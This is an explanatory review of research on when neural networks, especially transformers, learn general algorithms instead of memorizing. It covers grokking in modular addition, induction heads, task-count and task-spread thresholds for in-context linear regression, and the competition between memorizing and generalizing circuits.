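# What training data makes neural networks learn general algorithms instead of memorizing

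## What does it mean for a network to learn an algorithm instead of a lookup table?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Two networks can get every training example right in different ways. One may store the examples in its weights, like a lookup table, while the other may use its weights to carry out a procedure that also gives right answers for cases outside the examples. These outcomes are usually called memorization and generalization, and which one a network ends up with depends largely on its training data.

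Whether a network memorizes or generalizes depends on its training data, not only on its size. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which showed that networks with millions of weights can fit completely random labels, and that the same networks generalize well when the labels are real. Random labels follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by storing them.

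### Training, weights and the transformer

Training usually starts from random weights. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. Gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Researchers compute this loss only on the training examples, so they hold back other examples, the test data, to measure how well the network does on inputs it wasn't trained on.

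Many experiments add weight decay, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes as a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. If two sets of weights fit the data equally well, the set with smaller weights then has the lower total loss.

Most of the networks in this field are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers or other symbols) and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Each layer adds to these lists. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a query from the current position with a key from each of the others and copies information from the positions that match well. A feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It combines the information the heads have moved there and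 adds associated information from the weights. At the end, the network gives each possible answer a score, or logit. A circuit is a set of these parts that together carry out one identifiable computation.

### Tables, rules and shortcuts

One example is addition modulo 113, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113, so 110 + 5 gives 2. The inputs run from 0 to 112, so a full lookup table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the entries, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

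A network can fit those pairs with a memorizing solution, which stores the training cases in the weights and fails on new ones. Each fact, such as 110 + 5 giving 2, is spread over many weights rather than stored in one place like an entry in a literal table. Freeborn calls this a "distributed lookup table". Alternatively, the network can fit the pairs with a generalizing solution, which computes the answer with a rule that also works on unseen cases. Nanda and colleagues saw both in one run. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low and climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Such a late jump is called grokking.

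Instead of using the method taught at school, the network turned each number into an angle on a circle and added the angles. Full turns around the circle drop out of the sum, which leaves the remainder. The score for a candidate answer c was roughly a sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over five different values of k. Every cosine peaks when c is correct, while a wrong answer may score high at one value of k but not at all five.

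A shortcut, or heuristic, falls between a lookup table and the true algorithm. It is a simple rule that gives the right answer on most training cases but isn't the true procedure. Suppose the training pairs for modular addition came only from the 6,441 whose ordinary sum is below 113. Plain addition, without taking a remainder, would fit all of them and every held-out pair of the same kind, but it would fail on all 6,328 pairs whose sum is 113 or more. A perfect score on those held-out pairs therefore wouldn't show whether the network had learned modular addition or only plain addition.

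A network can do almost perfectly on new random examples without having learned a general algorithm. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to tell which points in a graph can reach each other by following links. The training graphs had 20 points and random links. The transformers solved almost every new random graph, where solving a graph meant giving the right answer for every pair of points. They solved almost none of the graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, or of two separate groups of ten with every point linked to all the others in its group. Adding layers and searching extensively over training settings did not help. Ye and colleagues trace the failure to a shortcut based on counting each point's links. It treats two points as connected if both have many links, which is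 usually correct in random graphs.

Real-world data contain unintended shortcuts. In one standard language task, a model must decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, cites two studies in which models that saw only the hypothesis did substantially better than chance.

A pressure toward simplicity, such as weight decay, does not always favor the true rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that the shortest rule that fits the training domain may rely on a pattern specific to that domain. It may even be a lookup table. If the training set for recognizing balanced strings (correctly paired brackets, say) has only two positive examples, a list of those two can be shorter than the general rule.

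### Learning in the weights and learning from the input

A transformer trained on modular addition has to rely on its weights to solve the task. Language models can also learn a task from examples in their input. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes in-context learning, which is solving a task from examples in the input with no change to the weights, from in-weights learning, which is answering from information that training stored in the weights.

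They also built separate tests for in-context and in-weights learning. Their transformers saw eight labeled images of handwritten characters, then a ninth image to label. To measure in-context learning, they showed four examples each of two characters that never appeared in training, and randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to them in every sequence. The transformer can learn which label goes with which character only from the sequence, and guessing is right half the time. To measure in-weights learning, they kept the labels from training but left the ninth character out of the eight examples. The answer has to come from the weights, and a guess is right about once in 1,600 tries.

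The distinction between in-weights and in-context learning is separate from the one between memorizing and generalizing. A network that learns the general rule for modular addition stores it entirely in its weights, and a network can also use its context to retrieve something memorized. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. With few chains in the set, the network learned to recognize which chain had produced a sequence and then use that chain's stored probabilities. This worked for sequences it had never seen but not for new chains, so the network was still memorizing, though it stored tasks instead of single cases.

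With enough chains, the same kind of network developed an induction head, the best-known circuit for in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe how it works in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Take the sequence K 7 P 3 K. At the 7, an attention head in an early layer records that the previous token was K. At the final K, a head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and raises the score of 7 as the next token. In the same way, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" leads to "sat". The circuit works for any tokens, which makes it an algorithm rather than a table of common phrases. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, where stored word statistics don't help.

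### How to tell which solution a network has

The most direct way to tell whether a network has learned an algorithm is an out-of-distribution test, which uses kinds of cases that the training data did not contain. The two-chain graphs provide one such test. What counts as a new kind depends on what the network might have memorized. A network that memorized the training Markov chains could also handle new sequences from them, so the test has to use new chains. But the test detects a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the chosen cases. It also doesn't identify the rule the network follows, whether the network passes or fails.

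Comparison with ideal predictors gives more detail. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used it on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list w of eight numbers. The network sees inputs x with targets y = w·x + noise, up to 16 pairs of them, and predicts each target from the pairs before it. In training, w always comes from a fixed set of M lists. Two formulas then mark the extremes:

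- The best possible memorizing predictor averages the M stored lists. Each list gets a weight proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the squared error of that list on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise.
- The best possible generalizing predictor ignores the stored lists and computes an estimate from the examples alone, by ridge regression: ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X and y collect the inputs and targets so far.

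*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison into a single score. The paper measures the distance d from the network's predictions h to the generalizing predictor G and to the memorizing predictor M, and computes r = (d(h,G) − d(h,M)) / d(G,M). The score (r + 1)/2 is 0 when the network matches G and 1 when it matches M. A network equally far from both scores one half, even if it resembles neither, so the absolute distances, which the paper also reports, matter too.

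The comparison requires formulas for the ideal predictors, and nobody has these for ordinary language. The predictors can also be too similar to tell apart. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) notes that with a large number of training tasks, ridge regression is nearly optimal on those tasks too, and that on training tasks both estimates approach the true w as the examples accumulate. A difference is most likely to show on new tasks and in short contexts. Finally, a network can match a predictor's outputs without using the same mechanism. When Gibson and colleagues blocked the induction head by forcing the later attention layer to spread its attention evenly, the transformer could still generalize to new chains if its internal representation was wide enough and there were enough training chains. It did so with the kind of circuit that is otherwise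 used for memorizing.

In circuit tracing, researchers disable one component or connection of a network at a time, for instance by replacing what it transmits with an average, and measure how the output changes. Nanda and colleagues used this method to check their account of modular addition. Removing the five frequencies that the circuit used reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it.

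However, more than one circuit may pass such checks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports many different circuits in the same trained feed-forward network that reproduced its behavior perfectly, and several valid but incompatible interpretations of a single circuit. An explanation of one network also may not apply to another. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that transformers structurally similar to Nanda's often carry out modular addition by a method called the "Pizza" instead of the angle addition described above, called the "Clock". According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the Pizza multiplies each cosine term by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. The factor is never negative, so the correct answer still gets the highest score. Researchers can therefore distinguish the methods by the scores behind the answers, but not by accuracy.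 *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm underlies both methods. Whether two networks have learned "the same" algorithm thus depends partly on how much detail the description includes.

Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small transformers without feed-forward layers, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

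### Algorithms, search and goals

A general algorithm is any procedure that stays correct beyond the training cases. Learned search is much narrower. It is computation inside a trained network that works out the consequences of possible steps before choosing one. For example, a network is searching if, at a fork in a maze, it internally follows each corridor for a few steps, finds a dead end in one, and outputs the other. Goal-directed computation represents an outcome and selects actions because they lead to it.

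Most general algorithms don't involve search, in the sense of trying possible steps and working out where each one leads. A network that has learned addition modulo 113 uses a fixed calculation to score all 113 candidate answers, then outputs the one with the highest score, without exploring further steps from any of them. An induction head searches only in the everyday sense, by matching the current token against earlier text.

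Richer internal structure does not by itself change this. Beckmann and Queloz discuss Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Its internal activity encodes the state of all 64 squares, and when the experimenters altered that encoding, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board. The network therefore has a working model of the game, but naming a legal move requires knowing only the current board, not looking ahead or trying to win.

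Search and goals can also occur separately. A network that predicts a chess player's next move might follow several lines of play to see which one such a player would choose. It would be searching in order to predict, and it need not represent a won game as something its own outputs should bring about. Another network could represent a target and have stored, for each target, the action that leads toward it. Changing the represented target would then change the action, although the network never looked ahead.

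Outputs alone rarely show which of these a network has learned. Ridge regression finds the coefficients that minimize the squared error plus a penalty, so a transformer that matches it has in effect solved an optimization problem. The transformer may have used a fixed formula or improved a guess from layer to layer, and its predictions could be the same either way. Alignment researchers call optimization that arises inside a trained network mesa-optimization, and Olsson and colleagues call in-context learning an obvious future mechanism for it, "whether or not it does so today".

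## How many different tasks must a network see before it learns the general method?

In linear regression with eight hidden coefficients, the best-studied case, a network must see somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 different tasks before it learns the general method. Raventós and colleagues found this in 2023, and much of the later work starts from their experiment. The threshold doesn't carry over to other problems, because it depends on the size of the network, the size of the problem and how the tasks are spread. In one later experiment, four well-chosen tasks were enough. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that for text, it isn't clear how to divide the training data into tasks and count them.

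### The regression experiment

Each task here is a hidden list of eight numbers, which the transformer has to infer from examples. Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew M lists at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Each training sequence used one of these lists with 16 new inputs and new noise, so no sequence appeared twice. Only the lists repeated, so they were the only thing the transformer could usefully memorize.

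The main transformer had eight layers and trained for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in total, whatever the value of M. With 64 lists, it saw each one about two million times, and with 2¹⁴ = 16,384 lists, about 7,800 times. The researchers then measured its error on fresh sequences from the training lists and on sequences from newly drawn lists.

They compared these errors with those of the two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor averages only the M training lists, giving more weight to those that fit the examples well. The generalizing predictor, ridge regression, is equivalent to the same kind of average over every possible list, with each list also weighted by its probability under the Gaussian distribution that the tasks came from. Ridge regression has the lowest possible error on new tasks, but the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible error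 on the training tasks, so the training loss favors it.

The memorizing predictor and ridge regression can give very different estimates, even in one dimension. Suppose the training tasks have only two slopes, 1 and 3, and a new task has slope 5. The input contains four noiseless examples at x = 1, so y is 5 each time. Slope 1 misses every example by 4, which gives a squared error of E = 4 × 16 = 64. Slope 3 misses by 2, which gives E = 4 × 4 = 16. The memorizing predictor weights each slope in proportion to exp(−E/2σ²). With the experiment's noise variance of σ² = 0.25, the weights are proportional to exp(−128) and exp(−32), so slope 3 gets about 5 × 10⁴¹ times the weight of slope 1, and the estimate is 3 to forty decimal places. Slope 3 fits the examples badly, but its weight depends only on how it compares with slope 1, so more examples of the same kind would move the estimate even closer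 to 3. Ridge regression divides the sum of the products xy, which is 20, by the sum of the squares x² plus the noise variance, which is 4.25, and gives about 4.7. The noise variance pulls the estimate slightly toward zero, but this effect shrinks with more examples, and 16 such examples would give an estimate of 4.92.

On a training task, however, the memorizing predictor is more accurate. If the true slope is 3, it again gives 3, which is now correct, while ridge regression gives 12/4.25, or about 2.8. A network that carries out ridge regression therefore has a higher training loss than one that memorizes the training tasks.

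### The threshold

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's error on the training tasks was close to the memorizing predictor's, and it did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it began to outperform the memorizing predictor on new tasks but lost some accuracy on the training tasks. Its error then approached that of ridge regression. The change was gradual, with no obvious threshold in a plot of error against the number of tasks.

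The threshold appeared when Raventós and colleagues increased the amount of data per task by raising the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024, while keeping the lists and the number of steps the same. Between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra data moved the transformer's predictions away from ridge regression, as one would expect if seeing each list more often helped it memorize the list. From 2¹⁵ tasks upward, the extra data moved the predictions closer to ridge regression and improved performance on new tasks, even though the extra sequences contained no new tasks and memorizing would still have given a lower training loss.

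Having too few sequences per task alone doesn't explain the reversal. With 2¹⁴ tasks, the transformer moved toward memorizing as the number of sequences per task rose from about 7,800 to 31,000. With 2¹⁵ tasks, it moved toward the general method as that number rose from about 3,900 to 15,600, although the two ranges overlap. Doubling the number of steps gave the same threshold as doubling the sequences per step.

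A smaller transformer with four layers had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and the threshold stayed in that range with eight times as much training data. With few tasks, this transformer came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then moved away. The step at which it came closest was roughly proportional to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks roughly doubled the number of steps. Above 2¹⁰ tasks, the transformer kept getting closer to ridge regression until the end of training.

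Researchers disagree about whether the threshold would hold under endless training. Gibson and colleagues hypothesize that above a critical number of tasks, about 7,000 in their Markov-chain experiments, a network never goes on to memorize. Two theories of simpler settings instead predict eventual memorization: *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) predicts it after enough training, and *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) predicts it once the training tokens outnumber the parameters of the process that generates the data.

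Above the threshold, the transformer might still have been memorizing, only imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each stored list in the memorizing predictor with a small cloud of nearby lists, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified predictor. They also tested the transformer on lists halfway between pairs of training lists. With 32 training tasks, it did no better than the original memorizing predictor. With 1,024, it beat that predictor but did worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

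The general method still depends on the kind of tasks in training. When the researchers drew the lists from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, transformers above the threshold matched the best predictor for that distribution instead.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold rises with the number of coefficients. It was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 coefficients, 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, or about 2,000 tasks per coefficient each time. Raventós and colleagues also lengthened the sequences and scaled the noise to match. The threshold grows slowly compared with the volume of the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. A predictor that relies on stored lists of coefficients needs one close to each new list, so it becomes less accurate relative to ridge regression as coefficients are added. With about a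 million training tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at every size tested, while the memorizing predictor moved further from it as the number of coefficients grew.

Weight decay lowers the threshold. When Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay over three orders of magnitude, the threshold fell consistently, but the transformer's overall performance also got worse. Larger networks have a higher threshold, up to a certain size. Adding layers to the small transformer or widening it raised its threshold, but widening the main transformer made no difference.

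Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) derived the linear growth mathematically in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, using a single attention layer without feed-forward layers or the usual normalization of attention. As the number of coefficients d grows in their model, the number of tasks and the length of the sequences must grow in proportion to d, and the number of training sequences in proportion to d². Their experiments with full transformers agreed with this scaling.

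The theory explains why the threshold is proportional to d better than why the threshold is so high. As Turnbull and Simon point out, this kind of model can't represent the memorizing predictor. Its trainable part reduces to a matrix of d(d + 1) numbers. For d = 8 that is 72 numbers, as many as in nine lists, so the model can't store thousands of lists. With few tasks it can still fit the training tasks better than new ones, because the matrix can adapt to the directions in which the training lists lie.

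### An earlier count with images

A year before the regression experiment, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) found a similar change with images of handwritten digits in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made each task by scrambling the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffling the ten labels, so one task might label every 3 as "7" and another as "0". The transformer saw up to 100 scrambled images in sequence and had to label each one using the earlier images and their labels.

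Three kinds of behavior appeared as the number of training tasks increased. With few tasks, the transformer labeled images from those tasks correctly from the start, and further examples didn't help. With more tasks, it needed examples to identify which training task it was facing, but it couldn't learn a new one. It learned unseen tasks from their examples only when trained on at least 2¹³ = 8,192 tasks.

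The method the transformer learned from training only on digits also worked on other images. Given 99 labeled pictures of clothing, it classified the next one correctly 62% of the time. On CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, its accuracy was only 19%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Kirsch and colleagues also repeated the training from different random starting points. With about 6,000 tasks, some runs memorized, others generalized, and almost none fell in between. With more tasks, all of them generalized. The average over many runs can therefore change gradually even when each run changes abruptly. The change was much smoother, though, when the training data were pictures of clothing.

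More tasks didn't always help within a fixed training time. After 50,000 steps, networks trained on very many tasks with few sequences per step had neither memorized the tasks nor learned the general method, and their loss had hardly moved. Larger batches shortened this plateau. Using the same label order for part of each batch removed it. The transformer memorized those easy cases first and then learned the general method.

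### How widely the tasks are spread

The number of training tasks doesn't show how different they are from one another. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the spread of the tasks directly. Each task was a linear regression whose list of ten coefficients, w, had length 1, so the tasks were points on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The researchers drew training tasks only from the cap within an angle φ of a chosen pole. At φ = 15° the training tasks are all similar, and at 180° they cover the whole sphere. In the main experiment every sequence had a new task, so the number of tasks was not a limiting factor.

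When the cap was narrower than about 120°, the transformer solved new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. When the cap was about 120° or wider, it solved them everywhere, with nearly the same error at every distance from the pole. Noise in the training targets raised this threshold to about 135°.

The ideal predictor for a cap can't do this, since it gives no weight to any task outside the cap. The best it can do for an outside task is choose the closest task inside. Transformers trained on caps of 45° or more did better at the opposite pole than the ideal predictor could, although they didn't solve tasks there well until the cap was much wider.

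In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so a 120° cap contains about 94% of it. The transformer generalizes on its own only to the remaining 6%. But coverage alone doesn't determine where the transition occurs. Goddard and colleagues found it near the same angle in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75% of the surface. Transformers with two, three and ten layers also had their transition near 120°.

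Transformers trained on narrow caps did better than ordinary least squares within those caps when they had only a few examples. Least squares needs ten examples to determine ten coefficients, whereas these transformers have less to infer from the examples because all their tasks lie near the pole.

To see how number and spread interact, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 transformers on 4 to 2,048 tasks from caps of 15° to 180°. They counted a kind of task as solved if the error was below 1% of its possible maximum. The results fall into three regions:

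| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks near the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Not solved | Not solved |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Solved | Not solved |
| Many, from a wide cap | Solved | Solved |

The number of training tasks a transformer needs to solve tasks near the opposite pole depends on how widely the training tasks are spread, as the diagonal boundary in the diagram shows. Transformers trained on a few tasks spread over a wide cap did poorly even inside the cap, probably because the tasks lay too far apart. A transformer trained on plenty of tasks can also solve new ones inside the cap but fail on the rest of the sphere.

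The 2,048 tasks that were enough here are compatible with the threshold of more than 16,000 in the earlier regression experiment, because the two experiments tested different things. Goddard and colleagues tested whether the error fell below a fixed level after one length of training. Raventós and colleagues tested whether more data per task would move the transformer toward ridge regression or away from it. A transformer can pass the error test and still move toward memorizing with further training.

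Other kinds of tasks have similar transitions at other angles. The transition came at about 135° in a classification task with two labels. When each task was a small nonlinear network, the transition came at about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers sampled that network's weights. They note that it is less clear how to measure the similarity of two tasks for nonlinear problems.

Even the opposite pole isn't entirely new to the transformer. Its list is the pole's list with every sign reversed, and any cap, however narrow, contains lists that together involve all ten directions. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some directions are missing by drawing training tasks from several lower-dimensional subspaces, which are like planes through the center of ordinary space. They proved that a trained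 single layer of linear attention also solves tasks between these subspaces, where there was practically no training data, as long as the new list is a sum of multiples of training lists. Otherwise, the error grows with the new list's angle from the training tasks.

A 15° cap covers every direction, but a full transformer trained on it still fails outside it, so covering every direction isn't sufficient. It does seem to be necessary, since Goddard and colleagues cite an experiment by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on lists at right angles to all the training lists.

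### Nonlinear tasks and well-chosen tasks

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) extended the theory to a family of nonlinear tasks. In a single-index task, the target depends on the input only through its component along one hidden direction a: y = f(a·x/√d) + noise. The tasks share the same curve f and differ only in the direction. The paper compared two simplified transformers with one attention layer each. The "kernel learner" turns the 32 input numbers into 559 fixed nonlinear features before the attention layer. The "feature learner" applies attention to the 32 numbers themselves and learns the curve afterwards.

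With 24 training tasks and 1.2 million training sequences, the errors were as follows. An error of 1 corresponds to always guessing the average.

| | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel learner | 0.037 | 0.657 |
| Feature learner | 0.046 | 0.354 |

More sequences would hardly help with new tasks. According to the theory, unlimited training would leave errors of about 0.67 and 0.36. Part of the reason is that 24 directions span at most 24 dimensions of a 32-dimensional space, so on average at least a quarter of a new direction's squared length lies outside their span.

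When Gu and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from 24 to 192 in 24 dimensions, both learners improved on new tasks, but the kernel learner became less accurate on the training tasks. In the limit of long sequences and unlimited training data, the kernel learner's error on the training tasks is approximately κ/α, where κ is the number of tasks per dimension and α is the number of examples per dimension. The feature learner's error stops growing at 5/(3α) once there is at least one task per dimension. The kernel learner therefore loses its advantage on the training tasks at κ = 5/3, which is 40 tasks in 24 dimensions. In the experiments, it lost this advantage between 24 and 48 tasks.

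This is far below the roughly 2,000 tasks per coefficient in the regression experiment, but it marks a different point, where one learner overtakes the other on familiar tasks. Much of the theory also relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't mathematically rigorous, although its predictions closely matched the simulations.

The smallest task counts come from experiments that choose the tasks instead of drawing them at random. Turnbull and Simon trained a simple network with fixed internal features on only four linear regression tasks, each defined by three coefficients. They placed the tasks at the corners of a regular tetrahedron centered on zero, so the tasks average to zero and are spread equally in all directions. The network learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly, and it hadn't begun to memorize the four tasks after a billion training sequences.

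Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks with eight coefficients, 16 examples and the same noise as in the original regression experiment. Every set of tasks had an average of zero and equal spread in every direction, but the sets differed in their finer statistics. With an ordinary random set, the transformer approached ridge regression and then began to memorize. Reducing the set's fourth-order statistics, which describe departures from a Gaussian shape that the average and spread don't capture, delayed memorization. When they removed these departures completely, the transformer was still generalizing at the end of training, even though 256 tasks is one sixty-fourth of the 16,384 at the lower edge of the original threshold.

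They conclude that whether a network learns the general method depends on how Gaussian the set of training tasks is, not on how many tasks it contains. Their evidence covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, where the experimenter knows which distribution to imitate. The finding still changes how to interpret the original threshold. Larger random sets of tasks look more Gaussian, so when Raventós and colleagues increased the number of tasks, they also made the set more Gaussian.

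## Why does the switch to a general method happen, and why does it sometimes reverse?

Memorizing a fixed set of tasks gives the lowest training loss, yet networks trained on enough tasks learn the general method. Some later lose it, which is called transience. There are three main explanations. The network may not have enough memory to store all the tasks. It may have enough memory but form the general circuit before it finishes memorizing. Or training may favor the general method because it is simpler, until there is enough data for the lower loss from memorizing to outweigh that simplicity.

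In the small networks that researchers have analyzed in detail, speed determines whether the general circuit appears, and memory probably determines whether it lasts. The simplicity account fits the timing of the reversal well but doesn't explain what changes inside the network.

### A race between two circuits

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested the memory explanation on a task that a network can solve either from its weights or from its input. They drew K random items, each a list of 63 numbers, and gave each item a fixed label of +1 or −1. Each training sequence showed 100 items with their labels, then repeated one of them without its label, and the network had to supply the label. It could remember the label from earlier sequences or find the copy in the current sequence and read the label there.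 As Chan and colleagues had done with images, they used new items to test whether the network could read labels from the sequence, and training items with no copy in the sequence to test whether it remembered them.

The transformer had one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. With far fewer than 10,000 items, it memorized the labels instead of learning to read them from the sequence, and with far more, it did the opposite.

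To explain the switch, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model with two sub-circuits whose scores add up to the final answer. The feed-forward network receives only the last item, so it can only memorize. The attention head receives the whole sequence and is described by two numbers, m and w. The first sets how strongly the head concentrates on items that match the last one, and the second sets how much the label it finds there counts in the answer.

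The two sub-circuits share no weights, but they learn from the same error. Early in training, m grows at the rate ε·w·eᵐ/L, where L is the number of labeled items in the sequence and ε is the average probability that the feed-forward network alone gives to the wrong label. The growth rate of w is also proportional to ε. When the feed-forward network is at chance, ε is 0.5. Once it has memorized the labels well enough to give the right one a probability of 99%, ε is 0.01, and the attention head's error signal is fifty times weaker. If memorization finishes first, the head stops learning. The head has little effect on the feed-forward network's learning at this stage, because an untrained head contributes almost nothing to the answer and so barely reduces the error.

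Whether the head succeeds therefore depends on the total error it receives before memorization is complete. In the theory's units, it needs about L√(2π)·e^(−m₀), where m₀ is the value of m at the start of training. For L = 100 and m₀ = 0, that is 251. Nguyen and Reddy trained feed-forward networks separately on different numbers of items, K, and found that the total error they supply grows as K^0.7. Ten times as many items take longer to memorize and supply about five times as much error. The threshold is the value of K at which the feed-forward network supplies as much error as the head needs.

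This reasoning predicts how the threshold depends on sequence length L, which a vaguer account of competition would not. The head's need grows in proportion to L, so the threshold should rise as L^(1/0.7), or about L^1.43. Doubling the length should therefore raise the threshold about 2.7 times. Nguyen and Reddy varied the length for the original transformer and measured an exponent of 1.41.

The same measurements are evidence against the memory explanation, at least for this network. The feed-forward network could memorize 50,000 items, five times the number at the threshold, so the transformer switched long before its memory was full. The theory does also cover networks with too little memory. In those networks, ε never falls to zero, so the head always learns eventually.

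The race also explains why identical training data can produce opposite results. The amount of error the head needs to learn depends exponentially on m₀, which is random. If one network starts at m₀ = 0.1 and another at −0.1, the second needs 22% more error, and its threshold number of items is a third higher. If the number of items falls between the two thresholds, the first network learns to use the sequence and the second only memorizes. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks close to the threshold. Nearly all either learned to read labels from the sequence fairly early or had not done so after 450,000 steps. Kirsch and colleagues had seen the same kind of split with scrambled digits.

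A small change in the data can also keep the head from starting to learn. In a random sequence, the correct label is slightly more common than the other one (50.5 out of 100 on average), because the copy of the last item always has it. This weak clue pushes w in the right direction before the head can match items. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every sequence exactly 50 labels of each kind, the clue disappeared, the threshold rose sharply, and many networks never learned to use the sequence.

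Nguyen and Reddy assume that the two sub-circuits are independent and don't derive this from the transformer. They also leave open whether memory limits matter in other networks.

### One boundary set by speed, another by memory

Gibson and colleagues found a case where both explanations seem to hold, each for a different number of tasks. Their two-layer transformer predicts the next symbol in sequences from K Markov chains with ten symbols. It can use the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs of consecutive symbols, either to recognize a stored chain or to predict the next symbol directly. After the sequence A B A B A C A, for example, counting single symbols gives A as the most likely next symbol, because A is the most common. Counting pairs gives B, because B followed the earlier A's twice and C followed only once.

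The four combinations correspond to four phases of training, and circuit tracing found a different circuit in each:

| Phase | Prediction | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Counting symbols | Common symbols are likely to come next | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the first feed-forward layer turns the average into a prediction |
| Recognizing a chain by its symbols | Stored probabilities of the chain whose symbol counts fit best | The same average, plus the current symbol, goes through both feed-forward layers, which retrieve the stored probabilities |
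| Counting pairs | Whatever followed the current symbol earlier | Induction head |
| Recognizing a chain by its pairs | Stored probabilities of the chain whose pairs fit best | The first feed-forward layer encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the second feed-forward layer decodes the average |

The averaged code in the last circuit represents which chain the sequence comes from. When Gibson and colleagues took this code from a sequence of chain B and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence of chain A, the network predicted using chain B's probabilities. Recognition has an advantage on the training chains because identifying which of 64 known chains produced a sequence takes fewer symbols than estimating all of that chain's probabilities from scratch.

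Every network begins by counting symbols. A network trained on fewer than about 94 chains then learns to recognize the chains, first by their symbols and gradually by their symbol pairs. With more than 94, it abruptly forms an induction head. Between 94 and about 7,000 chains, further training replaces the induction head with recognition, but above 7,000 the induction head appears to stay.

The lower boundary depends on whether the network forms an induction head before it memorizes the chains. More chains take longer to memorize, but the induction head forms after about the same number of steps however many chains there are. At 94 chains, some of the 64 trained networks formed the head early and others never did.

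Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation with two interventions. In the first, they scaled down the gradient for the part of the first attention layer that looks at the previous symbol. This slowed the induction head's formation and roughly doubled the threshold. A lack of memory can't explain that shift, because the intervention didn't change what the network could compute or store. In the second, they fed the true identity of the chain into the second feed-forward layer, which sped up memorization and raised the threshold about tenfold. This result is harder to interpret, because the network also no longer had to work out the identity.

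The induction head forms suddenly because it needs two parts that are of little use alone. The first layer must copy the previous symbol to each position, and the second must match the current symbol against these copies. If each part is at 1% of its final strength, their combined effect is about 0.01% of its final strength, so the loss hardly falls and the gradient is weak. Gibson and colleagues showed that small regularities in the sequences get both parts started. For example, the next symbol is slightly more likely than chance to repeat the one before last, which favors attention to the previous position. When they removed this regularity in a simplified version of the transformer, that attention started more slowly, as their theory had predicted.

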